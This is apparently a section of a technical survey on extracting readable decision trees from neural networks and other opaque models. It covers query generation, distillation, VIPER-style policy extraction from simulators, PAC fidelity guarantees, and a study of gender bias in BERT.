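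Jiang tested the method on six regression data sets of 167 to 1,030 records. The teacher was BART, an ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small trees, rather than a neural network. Born-again trees had significantly lower squared error than CART trees on all six data sets at a maximum depth of three, and on five of the six at a maximum depth of four or five. They also had more leaves in most cases, which accounts for some of the advantage. The CART trees learned from the true outcomes, while the born-again trees learned from BART's predictions for a much larger set of records, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the teacher's labels and how much from the extra records. Jiang measured error against the true outcomes and did not report fidelity to BART.

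Vidal and Schiffer's *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) reuses the name "born-again" for an exact conversion of a forest into a single tree. The method works from the regions that the forest's trees define and needs no sampled queries.

### Adding noise and interpolating

Another way to alter a record is to add a little noise to every feature. Frank and Pfahringer, in *Improving on Bagging with Input Smearing*, point out that adding Gaussian noise to randomly chosen records is equivalent to sampling from a kernel density estimate of the joint distribution. Trepan also uses kernel estimates, but it makes a separate one for each feature, so in effect it takes each value in a query from a different patient, while the noise method takes them all from the same patient. Zhou and Hooker's extractor works similarly to the noise method.

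Generating noisy records that reach a given node is easy when each test compares one numeric feature with a threshold. The records' density is a Gaussian mixture with one component per original record, so Bastani and colleagues' formula for reweighting components applies without change. Choosing how much noise to add is harder. Frank and Pfahringer used cross-validation to choose a noise width between 0 and 0.3 standard deviations for each of 22 classification data sets, and the average chosen width ranged from 0 to 0.29. For data on spam emails, the chosen width was always zero, probably because Gaussian noise suits word counts poorly. They were building ensembles and kept each record's original label, so the best widths for tree extraction may differ, but the variation is a reason to tune the width for each data set.

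*ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) uses the network to label points interpolated from the training data. The algorithm also handles networks with continuous outputs, and it can choose features by how significantly each affects the network's output. Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws report that it compared favourably with CART in three case studies, but their summary gives no fidelity figures.

The simplest form of interpolation picks a random point on the line between two records. If a, b and c are equal in both records, they are also equal at every point on that line. The next table shows how several ways of making queries affect a correlation of 0.9 between two features, using random pairs of records for interpolation.

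| How the query is made | Resulting correlation |
|---|---|
| Draw each feature from its own marginal distribution | 0 |
| Swap one of 13 features in half of the records | 0.83 |
| Add noise of 0.3 standard deviations to every feature | 0.83 |
| Pick a random point between two records | 0.90 |

Interpolation preserves correlations but not the shape of the data. It reduces the variance of each feature by a third on average, so extreme values become rarer. If the data form two separate clouds, many queries fall in the gap between them. A yes/no feature can also take a value such as 0.4, which no real record has.

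It is easy to generate queries that reach a given node when every test on the path to it compares one feature with a threshold. The inputs that reach the node then form a box, and any point between two records in the box is also in the box, so every query generated this way reaches the node. Nine patient records provide 36 pairs and an unlimited number of points between them, although all those points still depend on the same nine patients. This method does not work for m-of-n tests, because a point between two inputs that pass such a test may fail it.

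### ExTree and logistic leaves

ExTree, which Dancey and colleagues introduced in 2004, keeps Trepan's data model, which ignores links between features, but builds a more conventional tree. As Dancey, Bandar and McLean explain in *Logistic Model Tree Extraction From Artificial Neural Networks* (2007), it uses single-feature tests and a modified gain ratio, grows the tree depth first, and prunes it in a similar way to C4.5. (*A Survey of Neural Trees* calls these CART trees, but the 2007 paper describes C4.5-style tests.)

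The 2007 paper introduces a successor, ExLMT, which puts a logistic regression at each leaf instead of a fixed class. A logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability, so its boundary can slope. ExLMT generates all its queries before growing the tree and does not target them at particular nodes. The paper's kernel formula has the same faulty exponent as the one in Craven's thesis.

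Dancey and colleagues compared ExLMT, ExTree and C4.5 on 12 public data sets, repeating ten-fold cross-validation ten times. Unlike Craven, they measured how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks. Across the 12 data sets, ExLMT's fidelity was significantly higher than that of C4.5 (p = 0.001) or ExTree (p = 0.002). On two data sets, Iris and Zoo, the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks more often than ExLMT's did, although C4.5 did not use the networks. ExLMT was more accurate than either of the others on all 12 data sets, and on seven its accuracy was within one percentage point of the network's.

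ExTree and ExLMT use the same data model, so this comparison measures the benefit of logistic leaves, not of better queries. But a more flexible model can make the choice of queries less important. A single logistic regression can reproduce the network in the four-input example on all 16 inputs, because that network is a weighted sum with a threshold. Readers would then see that d has twice the weight of any other feature. On a diabetes data set, ExLMT's tree had seven nodes and C4.5's had 25, but four of ExLMT's seven were leaves with formulas. Dancey and colleagues accept that people may differ on which kind of tree is easier to understand.

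### Searching for prototypes

Krishnan, Sivakumar and Bhattacharya (1999), in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks*, used a genetic algorithm to find inputs for the tree learner. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidates, then makes new ones by combining values from the best and changing a few values at random. Their algorithm queries the network to find prototypes, a second procedure selects some of them, and ID3 or C5.0 (C4.5's successor) builds a tree from the selection. They report that the trees were accurate and comprehensible, but their summary gives no fidelity figures.

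How well such a search preserves links between features depends on how it scores candidates. If the score is only the strength of the network's output for a class, nothing keeps the search close to real data, and combining two candidates can break their links just as swapping values does. In the four-input example, the highest-scoring input for an output of 1 has all four features equal to 1, and the highest-scoring input for 0 has them all equal to 0. Each feature separates these two prototypes perfectly, so the learner has no basis for choosing a over d. Such prototypes also lie far from the network's decision boundary, so they give little guidance on where to put a threshold. Penalising candidates that break the path constraints could direct the search to a particular node, and a second penalty could keep candidates near the data, but that would again require a data model.

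In *Active Sampling for Learning Interpretable Surrogate Machine Learning Models*, Saadallah and Morik (2020) build a tree's training set in several rounds, using the opaque model's predictions to choose which examples to add. This can put more queries where they are most informative. It also changes the distribution that the tree learns from, so a learner that uses this method needs real cases, or a correction for the uneven sampling, to judge which tests matter most.

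Some recent methods search for trees instead of inputs to query. Jiang also tested evolutionary trees, which improve a population of whole trees by mutation and selection. With a maximum depth of three, they beat born-again trees on three data sets and lost on the other three. *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (2026) trains a neural generator on decision trees and then searches among the trees the generator can produce. Both methods need labelled examples, so they could replace the greedy learner in an extractor but would not help choose which inputs to query.

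### The soft decision tree

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton suggest that if real unlabelled data are unavailable, a neural generative model may be able to supply queries by producing artificial data from a similar distribution, which the trained network could then label. They report no experiments with generated data. Their results come from distillation, in which a tree learns from the probabilities that the network gives to each class. For example, an image of a 3 might have a target of 0.8 for "3" and 0.15 for "8", with the rest spread over other digits. These targets give the tree more information about each example without adding new examples.

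Distillation works well with a soft decision tree because gradient descent can adjust all of its parameters together. Each internal node has a filter w, which contains one weight for every input feature, and a bias b. For an input x, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The input takes the left branch with probability 1 − p(x). The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, so two branches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Each leaf has a fixed distribution over the classes, and the tree uses the distribution from the leaf with the highest probability. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

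Suppose leaf ℓ has path probability P_ℓ and gives class k a probability of Q_ℓₖ, while the target probability is Tₖ. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the leaves, weighted by their path probabilities:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q_ℓₖ

The paper prints an extra logarithm around the outer sum. This must be a mistake, since the sum is negative and so has no real logarithm. Training also penalises nodes that send nearly all inputs down one branch, because such nodes tended to get stuck. The penalty halves with each level of depth, since uneven splits may be appropriate at deeper nodes.

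On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth eight reached at most 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the true labels. A tree that learned from a mixture of true labels and the network's predictions reached 96.76%, and the network itself reached 99.21%. Distillation closed almost half of the gap between the first tree and the network. Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that the distilled tree agreed with the network on between 95.97% and 97.55% of test images, and the other tree on between 93.66% and 95.24%. Distillation must therefore have raised fidelity as well as accuracy.

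Distillation also raised the tree's accuracy on two other data sets. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60% on final outcomes of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% on printed letters described by numeric measurements. The teacher for the letters, an ensemble of networks, had an accuracy of 95.9%, so the tree and the teacher must have disagreed on at least 14.9% of the letters.

A soft tree is harder to read than an ordinary one. With eight levels of tests, it has 255 internal nodes, and each of its MNIST filters has 784 weights. A person can view a filter as an image and may see, for example, that it detects the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8, but weights for a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol can't be viewed this way. Soft branches also make it harder to target queries, because every input reaches every leaf with some probability, so paths place no strict constraints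 on the inputs.

### Neural generators as data models

Several kinds of neural generator can make artificial table rows. A generative adversarial network trains one network to turn random numbers into rows and another to distinguish those rows from real ones. A variational autoencoder learns to compress rows into a few numbers and reconstruct them, and it can then turn random numbers into new rows. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data in small steps. According to *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), CTGAN, a popular adversarial generator, builds on the older Gaussian mixture model by using it to prepare continuous columns.

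All of these can capture links between features, but it is often difficult to restrict their samples to those that meet a node's constraints. Rejection sampling works with any of them but is as wasteful as before. *What-If Decision Support for Product Line Extension Using Conditional Deep Generative Models* (2025) presents a variational autoencoder that samples from conditional distributions chosen by the user. For a node that requires cholesterol above 200, a learner could draw a value above 200 and have the model fill in the other features. If the node had several constraints, the learner would have to draw the constrained values together to preserve the links among them. According to the paper, Bayesian networks, which Craven suggested for the telephone task, are poorly suited to sampling from arbitrary conditional distributions when there are many features.

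With only a few hundred patients, such a generator is itself short of training data. A tabular foundation model may reduce this problem because it has already learned from many other tables. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) notes that one such model, TabPFN, can generate rows for a new data set without further training, but does so slowly.

A more complex generator does not always produce more realistic data. In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025), a classifier could tell CTGAN's rows from real ones about 70% of the time on the Nursery data, which describe applications to nursery schools. The standard version contains every combination of its eight features exactly once, so the features are independent and Trepan's marginal distributions would have described them perfectly.

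This kind of classifier roughly indicates how much a tree's fidelity might differ between real and generated inputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the tree and the network disagree are one such set, so the tree's fidelity on real and generated inputs can't differ by more than this distance. If real and generated rows are equally common, a classifier that separates them with accuracy A implies a distance of at least 2A − 1. With an accuracy of 70%, the distance is at least 0.4, so a tree with 95% fidelity on generated rows could have only 55% on real ones. The true gap will usually be much smaller. On the Nursery data, the classifier also used the generated class labels, which a tree extractor would replace with the network's.

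### What generated queries did for tree students

*GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing neural generators as data models. Its teachers are tabular foundation models, which are slow because they need a table of labelled examples for every prediction. A smaller student model is trained in two stages. It first learns only from generated rows, which the teacher labels with class probabilities. It then trains on real rows, using both the true labels and the teacher's predictions. The teacher predicts each real row's label from a table that excludes that row, so it can't copy the answer.

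They derive a sufficient condition for generated queries alone to do better than real data alone. The cost of using M generated rows has the form

B · TV(P, Q) + 2C/√M

where P and Q are the distributions of real and generated inputs, TV is their total variation distance, and B and C don't depend on M. Four times as many queries halve the second term but leave the first unchanged. Extra queries therefore cannot make up for a poor data model, as in the four-input example. The experiments fit this pattern. For neural students with the generator TabPFGen, going from one generated row per real row to ten raised first-stage AUC by 0.98 points on two-class tasks, and going from ten to 40 added only 0.29. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

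The choice of generator affected how well neural students performed. A copula, which combines realistic marginals with simple dependence, often did worse in the first stage than distillation from real rows, even with many queries. TabPFGen and a diffusion model, TabDiff, generally did better. But Qin and colleagues used only TabPFGen for tree students. The next table shows the trees' average change in AUC on two-class tasks, compared with training on real labels alone.

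| Teacher | Student | Generated rows only | Real rows only | Generated, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | LightGBM | +0.79 | +0.92 | +1.53 |
| TabICL | XGBoost | +0.96 | +1.11 | +1.37 |
| TabPFN | LightGBM | −2.57 | +0.91 | +1.32 |
| TabPFN | XGBoost | −2.71 | +1.14 | +1.38 |

Training on generated rows alone helped with one teacher and hurt with the other. The same generator was used for both, so the realism of the rows can't fully explain the difference. The teachers may behave differently on rows that don't quite resemble real data. Finishing with real rows gave the best result in all four cases, though part of that gain may come from the extra training, which can add trees to the student.

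The LightGBM and XGBoost students are large ensembles of trees, so people can't read them as explanations. The same is true of the tree ensembles in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which a proprietary system distills from that model for speed.

Other recent work does aim to explain models. *ReasonX* (2026) describes plausible synthetic data as an established way to train surrogate trees. It also uses fidelity at a single leaf, which can reveal an unreliable explanation even when the tree as a whole agrees well with the model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits trees to a model's behaviour around one input, using randomly changed copies of that input as queries. It also measures fidelity on randomly changed inputs, so a high score is only weak evidence that the tree agrees with the model on real cases nearby.

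None of this work isolates the effect of a neural generator on the fidelity of a single readable tree, and none of it uses a language model to generate the queries. Qin and colleagues compare generators, but they use neural students and measure AUC against true labels. A direct test would hold the network, the tree learner, the size limit and the number of queries fixed, change only the generator, and measure fidelity on held-out real records. The generators tested should include independent marginals and slight alterations of real records, since both take much less computation than a neural generator and either may be good enough.

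## Trees extracted from control policies, with a simulator supplying the queries

A control policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state of a system, such as stopping an elevator at the next floor. Many are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting the weights to earn more reward over time. A tree learner can treat each state as an input and the network's action as its class. It can get realistic states from the simulator in which the network trained, without fitting a data model.

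However, the states that a simulator produces depend on which policy chooses the actions. A car's position on the road depends on whether the network or the tree has been steering, whereas a patient's recorded blood pressure is the same whichever model is given the record. An extraction method must therefore specify whether it collects states with the network or the tree in control.

### Craven's elevator controller

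Craven collected his states while the network controlled the elevators. Crites and Barto had trained it to direct four cars in a simulated ten-storey building, where it did better than the best hand-designed methods. Its 31 input features included which call buttons passengers had pressed, how long ago, and where the other cars were. Its two outputs estimated the long-run values of stopping and continuing, and long waits lowered these values. The car took whichever action had the higher estimated value.

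Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours in which all passengers travelled down, and recorded 16,623 states with the network's action in each. He set aside a tenth of them for choosing the tree's size and gave the rest to Trepan, which produced a tree with four internal nodes and 14 conditions. He then measured the tree's fidelity on new 30-hour runs of the network under three traffic patterns.

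| Traffic | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| Down only | 89.4% |
| Down and up | 90.8% |
| Down, with twice as much up traffic | 91.9% |

Craven did not report how often the network chose its more common action, so it is hard to tell how much of this agreement a tree without any tests would have achieved.

The simulator supplied only some of Trepan's queries. Trepan had about 15,000 simulated states at the root, but after a split at least one child must have had fewer than the minimum of 10,000, so Trepan would have drawn the rest from its marginal distributions. Such a query could place a car at the highest floor where a passenger is waiting, even though nobody in the building has pressed a button. A longer simulation would have provided more realistic states for the deeper nodes.

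Craven also plotted the network's two values for a random sample of states. The values were usually almost equal where the tree and the network disagreed, and the tree nearly always chose the better action when one was clearly better. Fidelity counts every disagreement alike, so a score of 89.4% does not distinguish this tree from one that makes serious mistakes in 10.6% of states. Craven suggested adding a third class, "either", for states where the choice hardly matters.

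These values may still understate the harm the disagreements would do, because each one assumes that good decisions follow the current action. If the tree controlled the car, it would make the next decision too, and many small losses could add up. Craven did not report a test with the tree in control, so his results do not show how long passengers would wait.

### How small errors lead to new states

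Suppose a network drives a car along a straight road. At each step when the car is in the centre, a gust has a 2% chance of pushing it one metre to the right, and the network then immediately steers it back. In the network's runs, the car is in the centre about 98% of the time and never more than one metre away. A small tree that copies the network's braking but never steers would therefore agree with it in about 98% of these states.

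When this tree controls the car, the car stays one metre off centre after the first gust. If gusts are as likely there as in the centre, a second one pushes the car to two metres, a position that never occurred in the network's runs, and a third pushes it off the road. Gusts arrive every 50 steps on average, so the car lasts about 150 steps and spends a third of them in the centre. The network would have steered left in the other two thirds, so the tree's fidelity is about 33% on the states it reaches itself, compared with 98% on the network's states.

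The standard remedy is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as a loop. The student acts in the simulator, the expert labels the states the student visits, and the student trains again on all the states collected so far. In the driving example, the first tree's run would add about 100 off-centre states labelled "steer left". A test on the car's position would then help the tree fit the training data.

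Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared DAgger with Craven's approach of training only on states from the expert's own runs. They fitted about 40,000 simple policies, including trees, linear rules and small networks. DAgger's students earned more reward on both classic control problems and simulated robots. This supports letting the student take control, although the comparison combined all the types of student, so it doesn't show how much trees benefited.

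### VIPER

DAgger collects more relevant states but still treats all mistakes alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which also accounts for how much reward a mistake would lose.

1. The network controls the simulator for several runs, and VIPER records each state with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from its records, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be expensive.
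3. CART fits a tree to this training set.
4. The new tree controls the simulator for several runs. The network labels the states that the tree visits, and VIPER adds them to its records.
5. VIPER goes back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

To measure the cost of a mistake, let V(s) be the total future reward expected from state s if the network stays in control. Let Q(s, a) be the reward expected if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. The weight of a state is

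w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the network's action is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 9.9, the weight is 0.1. If the worst action is worth 0, the weight is 10, so VIPER draws that state 100 times as often. In the elevator case, near ties would have little influence on the tree. With three or more actions, the weight can exaggerate the loss from a disagreement, because it is based on the worst action and the tree may choose one nearly as good as the network's.

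VIPER therefore uses the value of each action, Q, as well as the network's choice, which is more than a membership query provides. When a network outputs only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much a mistake matters, although a network can be confident about a choice that matters little.

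Bastani and colleagues also proved an exact relationship between individual mistakes and lost reward:

network's reward − tree's reward = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, T(sₜ))]

Here T(sₜ) is the tree's action at step t, and the average is over states that occur when the tree is in control. A disagreement adds to the sum only if it lowers the expected reward.

Their example is a corridor with two rewards. In one version, the network walks eight steps left to a side door and goes through it for a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network in nine of its ten decisions, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one of its ten decisions but earns 29.5 at the other end. A learner that maximised agreement would therefore choose the always-left policy. The always-right policy's first eight disagreements don't reduce the reward still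 available, because the network could turn back and reach the door in time, and the ninth reduces it by 0.5.

They compared VIPER with DAgger on the Atari game Pong, using seven features such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and the network always scored 21. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
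|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On cart-pole, the balancing task also used in the Gaussian-mixture experiments, a VIPER tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward of 200. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014, or 96% of the network's 4,189.

VIPER's weights help more in some settings than in others. Kohler and colleagues found that a weighted version of DAgger gave the best results on Atari games. But Marton, Grams and colleagues found that when the trees were small, a simplified version of VIPER without the weights did about as well as the original (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024).

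The weights also make VIPER better suited to replacing a network than to describing it. A VIPER tree can disagree with the network often, provided that the disagreements lose little reward. Someone who wants to know when an elevator controller stops, including what it does when stopping and continuing are almost equally good, would do better with an unweighted tree and states from the controller's own runs. Bastani and colleagues reported reward and tree size but not fidelity, so their results don't show how closely the trees followed the networks' choices.

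Several later methods build on VIPER. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends it to groups of agents that act together. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a successor called MoËT achieved higher fidelity and higher reward than VIPER.

### Reward lost in extraction

Recent results vary widely. Marton and colleagues extracted trees that had up to eight levels of tests and averaged 292 nodes. *DiPRL* (2026) presents a method for learning readable policies directly and includes VIPER as a comparison. Ringer and Tokic allowed trees with up to 1,024 leaves in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). The next table compares the trees' rewards with those of their networks. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

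| Source | Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marton and colleagues | Cart-pole | 500 | 476 |
| Marton and colleagues | Lunar lander | 241 | −150 |
| Marton and colleagues | Pendulum | −191 | −854 |
| *DiPRL* | Lunar lander | 283 | 164 |
| *DiPRL* | Fetching a key to open a door | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
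| Ringer and Tokic | Walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees kept nearly all of the reward on cart-pole but lost about half of it on the two robots. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves probably caused that loss. If they collected states only from the networks' runs, as their description suggests, the shift in visited states is another possible cause. Their lunar-lander tree did better than its network, and they suggest the network had overfitted.

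Results can differ widely even on the same task. Marton and colleagues' trees earned 0.961 on a version of the door-and-key task, almost matching their network's 0.963, while the VIPER tree in *DiPRL* earned only 0.55.

Marton and colleagues' alternative, SYMPOL, trains a tree directly on the task by gradient descent. Its trees averaged only 50.5 nodes and scored −57 on lunar lander and −323 on pendulum. Both scores are better than those of the trees they extracted from networks, but the lunar-lander score is still far below the network's 241, so extraction is not the only cause of the loss there. A directly trained tree also doesn't help someone understand an existing network.

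### Making the trees smaller

A person can follow a single decision through one of VIPER's Pong trees, which had at most 16 levels, but would find it much harder to read all 769 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing trees too deep for people to work through.

Ringer and Tokic shrink a finished tree by removing the nodes it visits least often. Some rarely visited nodes are essential, so their algorithm runs the smaller tree in the simulator after each cut and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. On a version of lunar lander with continuous actions, the tree earned a reward of 236 with 1,024 leaves, 155 with 120 and 206 with 32. Rewards varied by about 100 points or more between runs, so the rise from 155 to 206 may be partly chance. Still, the tree with 32 leaves kept about 78% of the network's reward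 and is plausibly small enough for a person to read in full.

A tree can also make better use of a few tests by placing them where they are most useful, as Trepan does. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) compares trees of 3 to 31 tests. With enough tests, trees grown unevenly came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size.

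### What fidelity implies about reward

High fidelity does not guarantee equal performance, because a policy makes many decisions in each run. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracted trees from networks that control a team of five drones. Each tree had about 1,800 tests and a fidelity of 97.9%, which amounts to about four disagreements per drone in a run of 200 steps. In a formal model of the trees, the team captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks in simulation. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% for the trees and 0.2% for the networks.

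When the trees and networks disagreed helps to explain this difference. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was close enough to risk a collision. The trees therefore differed from the networks more in teamwork than in collision avoidance. Simplifications in the formal model may also explain part of the gap in captures.

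Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, shows how little fidelity alone can guarantee. Suppose the student disagrees with the network in a share ε of the states that the network visits, each reward is at most R in size, and a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value. The student then loses at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, this bound is 20,000Rε. But no two policies can differ in return by more than 200R, so the bound is useless unless fidelity exceeds 99%. Garrido-Merchán also derived a bound that weights each disagreement by how much it reduces the return. On a task with 16,944 reachable states, the weighted bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter. His student models were lists of logical rules, but both bounds also apply to trees.

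A tree's fidelity also depends on the features available to it. The fidelity of Farooq and Iqbal's trees rose from 78.2% with the drones' 14 raw measurements to 97.9% after the researchers added features such as the distance to the nearest target.

The features a tree tests also affect whether it still works when the environment changes. Garrido-Merchán extracted policies for a door-and-key task on an 8 × 8 grid and then tried them on grids of other sizes. Trees that tested exact grid coordinates scored zero. A list of nine rules about how objects relate to one another scored 0.947 on a 6 × 6 grid and 0.988 on a 16 × 16 grid. On control problems with only four to six numeric features and no such relations, trees from CART and VIPER scored higher than his rules.

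## Guarantees for extracted trees and the BERT gender-bias study

Fidelity measured on a limited set of inputs may be high partly by luck. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Valiant introduced in 1984, is the standard framework for limiting that luck. A PAC learner receives random examples from a distribution D, and the user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's hypothesis must then have an error of at most ε under D. In tree extraction, the network supplies the labels, so the error is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. The guarantee becomes

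Pr[fidelity ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − δ

The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to count trees. Suppose a learner chooses from a set H of trees and returns one that agrees with the network on all m random inputs. A tree with a true error above ε agrees on all m with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such tree in H passes is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

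m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A tree with ten tests on 22 yes/no features has 16,796 possible shapes, 22¹⁰ ways to assign features to the tests and 2¹¹ ways to label the leaves, so ln|H| is about 48.3. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the learner needs 1,026 inputs.

A tree with a size limit will rarely agree with the network on every input. Hoeffding's inequality still gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 10,391 inputs, the measured fidelity of every tree in H is within five percentage points of its true fidelity, again with 95% confidence.

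### When the queries come from a data model

Both calculations assume that the inputs come from D. Craven called sampling from an estimated distribution, as Trepan does, a reasonable heuristic, but warned that the PAC guarantee then no longer holds for the actual distribution. To keep the guarantee, the learner needs enough real inputs, which can be unlabelled.

A guarantee for the data model still implies something about real inputs if the two distributions are close. Fidelity under the real distribution P and under the data model Q cannot differ by more than their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), so

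fidelity under P ≥ fidelity under Q − TV(P, Q)

If fidelity is 95% under the data model and the distance is 0.10, fidelity on real inputs is guaranteed to be at least 85%. In the example with inputs a, b, c and d, the distance is 0.75, so the misleading tree's fidelity of 87.5% on queries guarantees only 12.5% on real data, where its actual fidelity is 50%.

The bound is hard to use because nobody knows the distance between the distributions of real and generated inputs. A guarantee requires an upper limit on that distance, but training a classifier to separate the two kinds of input gives only a lower limit, since a better classifier might separate them where the first one failed. The convergence theorem for mixture sampling has the same limitation because it covers only inputs drawn from the fitted mixture.

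### Checking fidelity on real inputs

It is easier to measure fidelity directly, on real inputs that the learner has not used. For n independent inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured fidelity p̂ differs from the true fidelity p by ε or more:

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Getting within two percentage points with 95% confidence means setting ε to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then n is ln(40)/0.0008, or 4,612 after rounding up. The check works for a tree from any extractor, however poor the extractor's data model.

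Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound because it holds for any value of p. If fidelity is near 95%, the normal approximation requires only about 460 inputs for the same margin. Small data sets still leave wide margins. If a researcher set aside 100 of the 303 heart-disease patients, the margin would be 13.6 points by Hoeffding's inequality and about 4.3 by the normal approximation.

The test inputs must play no part in choosing the tree. If a user compares 31 trees on them, one for each size from 1 to 31 tests, and keeps the best, the best tree's score will tend to be too high. Using 8,904 inputs would keep all 31 scores within two points of their true values at once. The inputs must also be independent, which is a problem for control policies because consecutive states in a simulator are usually very similar. A user could instead take one random state from each of many separate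 runs.

### Decision trees from BERT

*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* adapts a tree learner so that its trees have a PAC guarantee of fidelity under certain conditions. The study then uses the trees to look for gender bias in language models based on BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in text.

BERT takes sentences as input, so the features that a tree tests must be converted into sentences. *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) had already done this, and the tree study uses the same kind of example. A program fills a sentence template with a period of time, a location and an occupation, and hides the pronoun. The class is the gender of the pronoun to which the model assigns the higher probability. Each period, location and occupation is a yes/no feature for the tree learner.

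The 22 yes-or-no features have about 4.2 million combinations, but only 360 correspond to possible sentences. Most of the others would place a person in several periods at once or give no occupation. Setting each feature at random would produce a valid sentence about once in 11,650 attempts. Filling the template avoids the invalid combinations.

Blum and colleagues extracted rules of the form "if all these features hold, then so does this one". They replaced equivalence queries with random batches of examples, as Angluin had suggested, and treated any disagreement as a counterexample. The rules exposed links between occupation and gender.

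*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* reports that the extracted trees also indicated occupational gender bias, consistent with earlier work. A tree makes it easier to see which occupations are most affected, because a reader can follow the branch for each one.

A PAC guarantee adds little here, though, because there are only 360 possible sentences. A program can submit them all to the model and calculate the tree's fidelity exactly, and the study reports the true error. By the counting argument, a guarantee for ten tests would take 1,026 random sentences, almost three times as many as exist. The method would be more useful for a larger template. Ten slots with ten choices each would produce ten billion sentences, far too many to check.

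The paper does not state what distribution the sentences were drawn from, although a PAC guarantee applies only to that distribution. If every sentence was equally likely, unusual combinations of occupation, place and period counted as much as common ones.

Overall fidelity can also hide a failure on a single occupation. If a template had ten equally common occupations, a tree with 90% fidelity could choose a different pronoun from the model in every sentence about nurses and match the model everywhere else. Reporting fidelity separately for each occupation would be better for a study of bias.

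The queries are readable sentences, unlike the random strings of letters that Trepan could generate for NETtalk, but they represent only one way of writing about people. Blum and colleagues cite earlier evidence that changing the tense of a template changes the measured link between gender and occupation. A tree that matches BERT on all 360 sentences may therefore fail to match it when the same people are described in other words. A researcher could test this by collecting real sentences about people at work, hiding the pronouns and comparing the tree's predictions with BERT's.

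### Newer language models

No direct follow-up appears to have extracted trees with PAC guarantees from newer language models, but other methods have found related biases. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) had Apertus-8B-Base complete a sentence about a graduate who "wants to become a", varying the graduate's first name. The continuations for female names were concentrated in caring and teaching roles, including "nurse" and "teacher", while those for male names were more often professional, athletic or executive roles. This reverses the BERT task, since gender is part of the input and occupation is the output.

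*Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) is closer to tree extraction. It fits simpler models to a language model's medical predictions, and its experiments revealed biases and inaccuracies in what the language model had learned.

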